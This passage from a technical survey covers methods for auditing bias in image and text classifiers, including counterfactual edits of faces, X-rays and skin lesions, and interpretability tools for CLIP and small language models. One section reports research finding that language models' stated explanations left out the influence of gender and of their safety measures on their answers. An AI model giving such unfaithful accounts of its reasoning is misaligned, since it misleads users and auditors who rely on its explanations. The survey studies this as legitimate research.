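| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
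| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Pale skin made the label "attractive" more likely with every hair colour, and by much more than hair colour did alone. (For blond hair with pale skin, the paper's text reverses the direction of the changes, but the positive bias score fits only the direction given here.) Making skin paler also brightens part of the image, so the brightness test is a useful control. Brightening the whole image favoured neither label.

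However, brightening changed 19.2% of the labels, more than any other edit in the table. The bias score is close to zero only because about as many labels changed in each direction. So this classifier depends heavily on brightness, but the score does not show it.

Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for giving an image and its counterfactual different scores. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. This is encouraging, but the same generator made the images for both retraining and testing. The classifier might have learned to ignore pale skin in this generator's images and still respond to it in photographs.

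### What an edit should leave unchanged

Dash and colleagues would let the hair change with age, while a test of whether a model relies on age alone would keep the hair the same. The two tests answer different questions. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool would treat older applicants worse cares about everything that comes with age, but a developer trying to fix the tool needs to know whether it responds to grey hair, wrinkles or both.

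Whether other attributes can change along with the one being tested can affect the result. Bjøru and colleagues also audited an attractiveness classifier, estimating how often adding makeup would change its label from "not attractive" to "attractive" for young women without makeup. The label changed in 41% of cases when makeup could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows in their causal model, and in 35% when only makeup changed. Both figures are valid if the auditor says which effect each one measures.

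Some attributes may not be suitable for editing at all. Denton and colleagues decided not to edit CelebA's "male" attribute, and Dash and colleagues followed them. Editing it would change a bundle of features that celebrities of one gender tend to have, such as hair length and makeup, and present the result as what gender looks like. Denton and colleagues recommend changing only observable characteristics. In an audit, this also helps the developer see which characteristic matters, although it may miss a bias that appears only when several occur together.

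*AI alignment in medical imaging* instead generates chest X-rays with the patient's self-reported race changed. It is not obvious what such an edit should change in the image. The generator can only reproduce differences between racial groups in its training data, which may include differences in X-ray machine settings. If the edit changed a diagnosis, an auditor would have good reason to think the diagnostic model uses something associated with race, but would still have to find out what.

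### Whether one change is enough

An average change in score may be of little interest to a person who got the wrong label and wants to know what would have changed it. The December 2025 framework by Bjøru and colleagues addresses this with the *probability of sufficiency*. For a concept $C$ and a predicted label $\hat{y}$, it is

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(\hat{y}_{do(C=1)} = 1 \;\big|\; C = 0,\ \hat{y} = 0\big)$$

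The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases without the concept or the label that would get the label after adding the concept. The framework combines the classifier under study, a causal model of the concepts, and a generator that turns a list of concepts into an image. A concept can therefore affect the prediction only by changing the image.

Bjøru and colleagues applied this to a classifier that labels faces "young" or "old". Adding grey hair was enough to change "young" to "old" in 31.8% of cases, compared with only 0.2% for glasses. Grey hair is reasonable evidence of age, so the first figure alone does not show bias. It is more troubling that adding grey hair changed the label for 58.0% of the 519 men but only 18.1% of the 986 women. If the grey hair looked equally convincing on both, the classifier responds differently to the same evidence of age depending on gender.

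They also compared the probability of sufficiency with TCAV, using the attractiveness classifier. All the faces had the label "not attractive", and the sufficiency figures are for young people only:

| Change | Women: sufficiency | Women: TCAV | Men: sufficiency | Men: TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.977 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.714 |
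| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 0.646 |
| Add a smile | 0.242 | 0.642 | 0.181 | 0.588 |

TCAV ranks arched eyebrows highest for both men and women, but drawing arched eyebrows on a face almost never changes the label. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the concept vector picked up other attributes that accompany arched eyebrows in the photographs. That is plausible, but this part of the table does not establish it, because a small positive effect on every face could produce the same pattern. TCAV does not measure the size of an effect, and sufficiency includes only the faces whose label changes.

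The opposite edit is better evidence. Removing arched eyebrows from men who had them changed the label to "attractive" in 21.4% of cases. According to TCAV, a small step in that direction would raise the score for only 1.1% of men. The two methods disagree about the direction of the effect, which a difference in what counts as a large effect cannot easily explain. Either the concept vector represents something other than eyebrows, or the generator does more than remove the arch.

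The framework requires someone to supply the causal model, and data alone cannot fully determine it. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the direction of some arrows in the causal graph. They also calculated how much the answer could vary between equations consistent with the same graph and data. For makeup, it ranged from 40.1% to 44.2%, so here the exact equations mattered less than the decision to let makeup affect other attributes.

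### Letting the generator propose the attributes

So far somebody has had to choose the attribute before editing it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes how Google researchers got a generator to propose attributes instead. They used a method called StylEx, in four steps:

1. Train a classifier for the task, and continue only if it performs well (an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more).
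2. Train an image generator on the same pictures. The training penalises it if its version of a picture looks different from the original or gets a different prediction, so it has to represent even subtle details that the classifier uses.
3. Raise and lower each of the generator's internal settings on many images. Keep the settings that most often change the prediction by more than 0.15.
4. Show each remaining attribute to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers, who try to say what it is and why it might help the classifier.

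They tried this on eight tasks:

| Image | Task | Examples of what the panel saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the eye | Cataract | Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels; thicker eyeliner |
| Front of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins |
| Retina | Smoking | Wider veins |
| Retina | High blood pressure | Narrower arteries |
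| Retina | Sex | More or less visible vessels behind the retina |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | An enlarged heart chamber; a different exposure |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | More conspicuous bones; smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones |

Several of these are signs that doctors already know, such as the spokes of a cataract. Nobody had told the generator about them, so their appearance is good evidence that the method can find attributes that matter. The eyeliner is a shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same edit also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female. The panel thought that exposure might work similarly, because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and those images vary more in quality. (The paper contradicts itself on whether overexposure or underexposure raised the prediction.)

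Conspicuous bones may indicate dense bones, and some studies report that bone density differs between racial groups. The panel declined to conclude that this difference was biological, because race is a social category, medical research has a history of racism, and bone density also depends on living conditions that were not in the data. The panel considered the other two attributes likely confounders. Upper lung volume increases in a chronic lung disease for which Black patients may get less screening. The height of the collarbones depends partly on whether the patient is standing or lying in a hospital bed.

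Bedside X-rays tend to show higher collarbones, and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates, so the panel expected higher collarbones to make the model more likely to predict "Black". Instead, they made that prediction less likely. A possible reason is that White patients made up a larger share of the bedside images in this collection than of the other images. The edited images alone would not have revealed this.

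The researchers say that they did not design the method to assess causality. This caveat is right about medicine, since eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin, but it perhaps understates what the method shows about the classifier. If the edit adds only eyeliner and the prediction changes, then eyeliner caused the change, which is what auditors need to know.

The method also has practical weaknesses. The experts could not put some of the attributes into words. The researchers discarded attributes that moved the prediction in opposite directions, because these tended to come from unnatural images, but this might also discard a real bias that helps one group of patients and harms another.

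### Five skin-cancer classifiers

StylEx works best on pictures taken in a standard way, and its developers single out ordinary photographs of skin as difficult. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited skin-cancer classifiers with a different generator. They chose five:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
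- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose later version received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition, which the paper calls SIIM-ISIC

DeGrave and colleagues tested how well all five classifiers could tell melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. None did well on a collection of images from Stanford clinics that none had been trained on.

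For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generator on 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that reveals deeper layers of the skin, and another on 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator made two versions of every original image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking a quirk of the generator for something the classifier uses. They also changed the training so that the generator would alter an attribute only if this moved the prediction in the intended direction.

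Two dermatologists then looked at thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which picture was meant to be malignant. For each pair, they said which picture looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw. They used their own words instead of choosing from a list, so the method could uncover attributes nobody had thought to test, as long as a dermatologist could see and describe them.

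The classifiers used a mixture of sound and doubtful evidence:

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular pigment network | Influenced DeepDerm and both apps on dermatoscope images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
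| Blue-white veil | Mainly influenced SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | May reflect age or exposure to the sun, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes towards melanoma on photographs | May hint at the part of the body |
| Skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May hint at age or the part of the body |
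| Pink tint | Varied by classifier | Almost certainly irrelevant |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on photographs | No established use |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, which is reassuring. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. This may partly explain why such classifiers do worse on dark skin, though the darkening in the edits could be either a darker skin tone or poorer lighting.

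Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) how the dependence on hair may have arisen. If many of the melanomas in a training set were on hairy skin, a classifier could learn to associate the two. On dermatoscope images, the audit more often found the reverse association, which a training set with many harmless moles on hairy skin would explain in the same way. Nobody checked either explanation against the training images.

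The design measures how often dermatologists noticed a difference, not how much that difference affected the classifier. A subtle change that people overlook could still have a large effect. DeGrave and colleagues could measure the effect of the pink tint directly, because a simple formula can shift a photograph's colours without a generator. When they applied it to all 20,260 dermatoscope images, making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested.

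This is the most convincing result of the audit, because it does not depend on the generator or on anyone's judgement. It also shows that how often an attribute is noted can be a poor guide to its effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the tint had its largest measured effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by up to 0.17. Most of the other attributes in the table had no such check, because they are harder to change than colour. No comparable formula exists for adding an irregular pigment network, for example.

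### Diffusion models and newer audits

Most recent work replaces GANs with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, use one to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They add noise to the photograph, stopping halfway so that some of its structure remains, and then remove the noise step by step. At every step, the diffusion model makes the picture look more like a realistic retina, the gradient of a disease classifier pushes it towards "diseased" or "healthy", and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

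The generated pictures were hard to tell from real ones. Four AI researchers and six ophthalmologists saw sets of three pictures and tried to pick out the generated one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Ophthalmologists picked out about 90% of the pictures made with an older method that does not use a generative model. In another test, five ophthalmologists identified disease correctly in 81% of real pictures and 78% of generated ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues had selected especially realistic pictures for this test, so the 78% is probably higher than it would be for typical generated pictures. However, experts recognised generated cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

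Realism matters for audits because an unnatural picture can change a score by itself. But Ilanchezian and colleagues were not looking for bias, and their method would need care in an audit. The gradient of an ordinary classifier often produced hardly any visible change, so they had to combine it with the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to its input. The lesions in the finished pictures therefore partly reflect what the second classifier responds to, which could mislead an auditor who wanted to explain only the first.

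In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) use diffusion to audit existing diagnostic models. Their tool edits a chest X-ray according to a text prompt, such as a request for a lung mass. They started with X-rays that had no abnormal findings, added one disease at a time, and checked whether the models also became more confident about other diseases.

All of the models raised their predictions for other diseases when an edit added a single disease. A model called ElixrB raised its predictions for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, the least affected model, still raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles when the edit added a lung mass. The models seem to have learned partly to recognise that a patient is sick, which predicts almost every disease in a hospital's records.

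Some of this would be reasonable, since pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer. Some may also come from the edits, because radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in X-rays whose prompt had asked for something else. But changes of more than 50 percentiles across unrelated diseases are hard to explain by those two causes alone.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on real and edited X-rays together. On held-out images from the same collection, its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.90, up from 0.77 for a model trained only on the real images. On a collection from another source, performance improved for five of the six diseases. The new model relied much less on the old shortcut but acquired a smaller one in the opposite direction. Each edit had added only one disease, so the model learned that having one disease makes others less likely, and it underestimated them in patients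 who had several.

### Comparing a language model's reasons with its behaviour

In text, one can change a person's gender by changing a few words. A language model can also explain its answer, so one can check the explanation against the effect of the change. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the genders and kept the ages and descriptions the same. The model then chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender.

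This has the same design as the résumé experiment with "John" and "Jennifer", and it shows just as clearly that gender changed the answer and that the explanations did not reveal this.

To do this for whole sets of questions, Matton and colleagues measure two things for each concept in a question. The first is its causal effect, the difference between the model's answers to the original question $x$ and to versions in which the concept has another value $c'$:

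$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to c'}) \,\big\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. For the nurse question, the swap changed the probabilities of choosing the older and younger applicant from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so

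$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The other measurement is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender was 0%. *Causal concept faithfulness* is the correlation between this rate and the causal effect across all the concepts in the question. Suppose age and character had causal effects of 0.05 and 0.10, and the explanations cited them 67% and 84% of the time. The correlation would be about −0.95, because the explanations leave out gender, which has the largest effect, and emphasise the two concepts with smaller effects.

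A second language model lists the concepts in each question, proposes other values for them, rewrites the question, and judges which concepts an explanation treats as influential. Running every version many times would take a lot of compute, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. This model assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, so the results for one question can improve the estimates for others.

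They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, on questions designed to elicit social stereotypes. Each question describes two people and asks the model to choose between them without enough information to decide. It also includes a weak hint, such as what one of them was doing, that the model can use to justify a choice it made for another reason. The explanations matched the models' behaviour well for details of the setting, but less well for who the people were and what they were doing. In some cases a person's social identity influenced the answer and the explanation left this influence out. GPT-3.5 gave the most faithful explanations, although it was the oldest of the three models.

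Matton and colleagues also found that explanations hid the influence of the models' safety measures, which they had not set out to study. On medical questions, the explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

An unfair model can have a high faithfulness score. For example, a model that always favored women as nurses could score very well if its explanations always cited gender. Measuring the causal effect of gender would reveal the bias regardless of the explanations.

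## The view that bias should be traced to parts of the network

Editing a photograph can show that lipstick raises a smile classifier's score, but not how the network gets from the lipstick to the higher score. Some researchers consider a bias explained only once they have found the components responsible for it, worked out what those components represent, and shown that the bias shrinks without them. They test this last point by *ablation*, which means removing a component, or replacing its value with an average, and running the rest of the network as usual.

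Ablation is an intervention, so it can provide causal evidence that a concept vector alone does not. It also works on unedited photographs, which avoids the risk that an image generator changes more than the intended feature, such as lipstick. However, a bias may not be confined to one part of the network. After Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 suspicious neurons from a melanoma classifier, a red tint still disturbed its predictions.

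### CLIP as a sum of attention heads

CLIP can classify pictures without training on the labels. It turns the picture into a list of numbers, does the same with a caption for each label, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) worked out how much each part of the network contributes to the picture's list.

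They studied versions of CLIP that use a *vision transformer*. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* gather information from the patches, and then a small network called an MLP processes the result. Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total. Apart from a normalisation step, the final representation of an image $I$ is therefore a sum:

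$$M(I) = c_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h}(I) + \sum_l m_l(I)$$

Here $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m_l$ is the contribution of that layer's MLP, and $c_0$ is the starting value. All the terms lie in the same space as the captions, so we can measure how far each head moves a picture towards a caption.

Suppose CLIP has to label a photo of a duck in a forest as "waterbird" or "landbird". The heads that respond to shape contribute 0.03 towards "waterbird", the heads that respond to location contribute 0.05 towards "landbird", and everything else contributes 0.01 towards "waterbird", so "landbird" wins by 0.01. If the location heads favour neither label on average, replacing their contribution with that average leaves "waterbird" ahead by 0.04.

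To find out which heads respond to location, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with about 3,500 image descriptions, written by ChatGPT, and treats each head separately:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. Find the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in those contributions.
3. Subtract that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and go back to step 2.

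For one head, the first descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so it seems to specialise in shape. Others specialised in colours, letters, the number of objects or the location of the photo. Many heads had no clear theme.

They tested these names on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training set have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

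| Heads ablated | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The result for ViT-L-14 is impressive because it required no retraining. But ablating random heads in that model also gained ten points, so some of the improvement may have little to do with location. In the largest model, ViT-H-14, ablating the location heads gained only six points. Either location reaches the output by other routes in that model, or the background is not its main problem.

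The method measures only what a head adds directly to the output. An early head that detects water and passes this on to later heads would contribute almost nothing directly. Heads may also be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), which studies a different version of CLIP, points out that the network has few heads relative to the concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. The paper instead uses pairs of one neuron and one head.

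### Gender and age in CLIP's heads

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, applied this decomposition to social bias. They used CLIP to classify 25,416 photographs from FACET, a fairness benchmark, into 42 professions. CLIP was right 64.3% of the time, and its errors differed significantly by gender for 19 professions and by age for 7. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

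To measure such differences, they used Cramér's $V$. For two genders it is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions for men and women depart from a common pattern. $V$ is 0 if both groups get the same mixture of labels and 1 if the label reveals the gender completely. If "nurse" and "doctor" were the only labels, the figures for doctors would give a $V$ of about 0.40.

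The network has 384 heads. For each head and profession, Yasser and colleagues averaged the head's contribution over all the photographs of that profession. They used cosine similarity to compare this average with text describing the profession ("Doctor", "Physician") and demographic groups ("Woman", "Feminine face"). They flagged a head as potentially biased if it passed two thresholds for at least one profession. Its similarity to one demographic group had to be clearly higher than its similarity to the next closest group, and its similarity to the profession, whether positive or negative, had to be a minimum distance from zero. A head could pass both thresholds without matching gender better than it matched the profession.

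They chose the thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations, ablating the heads that each one selected, and keeping the combination that reduced $V$ the most without lowering accuracy. They did this on the same images that they used to report the result, which they acknowledge is partly circular. The search produced four suspects for gender and three for age:

| | Accuracy | Average $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
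| Gender: original | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Gender: four suspects ablated | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Gender: four random heads from the same layers | 64.16% | 0.381 |
| Age: original | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Age: three suspects ablated | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Age: three random heads from the same layers | 63.87% | 0.226 |

The comparison with random heads is not entirely fair, because the suspect heads were selected by a search, while the random figures are averages over ten draws. But the fall in gender $V$ is many times larger than the variation among the random draws, so luck in the search probably does not explain all of it. The suspect heads do seem to carry some gender bias, but they carry little of the total, since 95% of the original $V$ remains after their removal.

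The effect was much larger for doctors, and most of it came from a single head in the last layer. Ablating that head alone reduced $V$ for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237. Ablating all four heads raised the share of female doctors that CLIP recognised from 13.4% to 29.6%, and lowered the share it labelled as nurses from 78.2% to 55.3%. The figures for male doctors hardly changed. This is good evidence that the head contributes to CLIP's mislabelling of female doctors as nurses. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because CLIP now mistook more of them for doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosis and not as a repair.

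This method did not localise age bias. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and ablating the three components suspected of encoding age did not change the figure for older guards, though with only 29 of them, a small improvement would have been hard to detect. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the network encodes age more diffusely than gender, but acknowledge that their ranking may work badly for age. One of the three components was also the last-layer head that mattered most for gender, so even the bias the study located best does not have a dedicated component.

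*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) traces gender bias more coarsely, by debiasing one half of a model at a time. Debiasing only the image encoder closed the measured gender gap in CLIP. In PaliGemma2, another model that combines images and text, debiasing the text side nearly closed the gap. These results show where a repair works, but the bias could still come from somewhere else, because one half of a model can learn to compensate for the other.

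### Sparse features and a biography classifier

Single neurons are smaller than heads, but they often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to share. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

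$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error in the autoencoder's reconstruction. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Researchers hope that each feature then has one meaning, which a person can work out from the inputs that activate it most.

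Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as activations. A feature can have an obvious meaning and still make little difference when someone removes it, so they measured its *indirect effect* on an output $m$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

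The indirect effect of a feature $a$ is the change in the model's output on one text, $x_{\text{clean}}$, when $a$ is given the value it has for another text, $x_{\text{patch}}$. If there is no second text, the feature is set to zero. For example, if a classifier's score for "nurse" drops from 2.0 to 0.5 when a feature for female pronouns is set to zero, the indirect effect is −1.5.

Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, mostly with a version of Integrated Gradients. The same method produces heatmaps, but here it was applied to features with meanings instead of pixels. The features with the largest estimated effects, together with the connections between them, form a *sparse feature circuit*. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500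 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because an error term can contain much more information than a neuron.

They then tried to remove a bias. They took only male professors and female nurses from a collection of short professional biographies, and trained a classifier to tell the two professions apart. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the training data didn't indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

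The circuit for this classifier contained 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each feature most, looked at which words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. Many of these had to do with language associated with women. They set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

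| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features deleted using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
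| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time, so the deletion removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on it. After retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues could not attempt the same procedure with neurons, because they could interpret very few of them.

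This is the best evidence in favour of tracing a bias to components. The features had names, deleting them had the predicted effect, and people chose which ones to delete without any labels that separated gender from profession. But the test was easy in other ways. The researchers had planted the gender bias themselves, so they knew what to look for when they read the features. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards, and the classifier had only two professions to tell apart.

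### Concept circuits in vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer. To see how its features affect later ones, researchers have to run many inputs through the network and average the results. A *cross-layer transcoder* imitates the network's MLPs instead. It reads the input to the MLP at each layer, turns it into sparse features, and uses those features to predict the output of that MLP and all the later ones:

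$$z^l = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l\big), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the MLP at layer $l$, $\phi$ sets most features to zero, $z^l$ contains the features that remain, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted output. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on CLIP. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and real outputs was between 0.92 and 0.97, but the predictions were less accurate in the middle layers.

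The matrices $W$ stay the same for every image, so one can read connections between features directly from them. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use this to draw what they call concept circuits. The raw weight from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ measures how well what $s$ writes matches what $t$ reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

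where $L_{st}$ is the set of layers between them. Two features can have a large raw weight and almost never be active together, in which case the connection hardly matters. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by how often both features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\big]\; w_{s \to t}$$

A pair of features with a raw weight of 2.0 that is active together only 1% of the time has a final weight of 0.02. A pair with a raw weight of 0.5 that is active together 20% of the time has a final weight of 0.10.

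To check that these weights mean something, they took 50 ImageNet classes and ablated the ten concepts with the largest weights in each class's circuit. They did this for CLIP, for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and for DINO, which learned from images without labels:

| Accuracy | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random concepts ablated | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
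| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

For CLIP, the fall from 0.60 to 0.22 is large, and neither raw weight nor co-activation alone produces a comparable drop. The DINO result is less secure, because the advantage over raw weights is only five points and random ablation moved CLIP by six. The check also tests concepts rather than connections, and a concept may matter a great deal to a class without acting through the connection that the circuit shows.

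Chen and colleagues say that their circuits mainly cover the MLPs, reflect attention only indirectly, and do not fully capture causal relations. The focus on MLPs could be a serious limit for CLIP, because Gandelsman and colleagues found that its late attention heads make most of the direct contribution to the output and the MLPs very little. The MLPs can still matter by changing the input to later heads, which may be why ablating MLP features does so much damage. But the circuit would miss a head that passes information about a watery background directly to the output.

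### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also used circuits for individual images to repair a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output for Waterbirds. Then they found which features CLIP used for training images with water backgrounds and which it used for those with land backgrounds. They ablated the features that appeared in only one set, reasoning that these describe the background and that the shared features describe birds.

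| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land (worst group) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Concept circuit | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Random concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |

SpLiCE, the closest competitor, expresses CLIP's final output in terms of words and removes words that someone picks by hand, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The concept circuit beats it by 11 points without hand-picked words, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem and sort the images by it.

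It is less clear that the repair made the classifier ignore the background. Random ablation made the classifier answer "landbird" more often, which raised the first column to 1.00 and lowered the second to 0.22. A repair that made it answer "waterbird" more often would lower the first column and raise the second, and the concept circuit did move them in those directions. Accuracy for landbirds on water would help to show whether the classifier had stopped using the background, but Chen and colleagues report only the two groups on land. That accuracy should rise or at least hold steady if the classifier had stopped using the background, but would fall if it had come to prefer "waterbird" in general.

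The method could also mistake features of the birds for background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. So about 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, and more than 98% of the images with land show landbirds. Unless someone balances the two sets first, a feature for webbed feet could easily turn up only in the water set, and the method would delete it as background.

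### When a shortcut looks causal

The Waterbirds repair starts from a known shortcut, but Chen and colleagues propose a rule for finding unknown ones without human annotation. They find the concept that most influences the score for a class, then look at the earlier concepts connected to it. They call a concept with a high weight spurious if it rarely occurs in pictures of the class, and causal if it occurs often. Concepts that occur often but have a low weight are "non-discriminative", meaning that the network does not use them.

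In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported both. Recovering them is encouraging, but two known examples don't show how many shortcuts the rule misses or how many good features it flags by mistake.

Both examples also happen to suit the rule. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%, so feeders are uncommon enough to look suspicious. Water, by contrast, is present in 95% of the waterbird pictures. If a network relied on it, water would have a high weight and occur often, so the rule would classify it as causal. The rule would do even worse on Marks and colleagues' biography classifier. Every nurse in the training data was a woman, so the features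 that they deleted would count as causal for "nurse".

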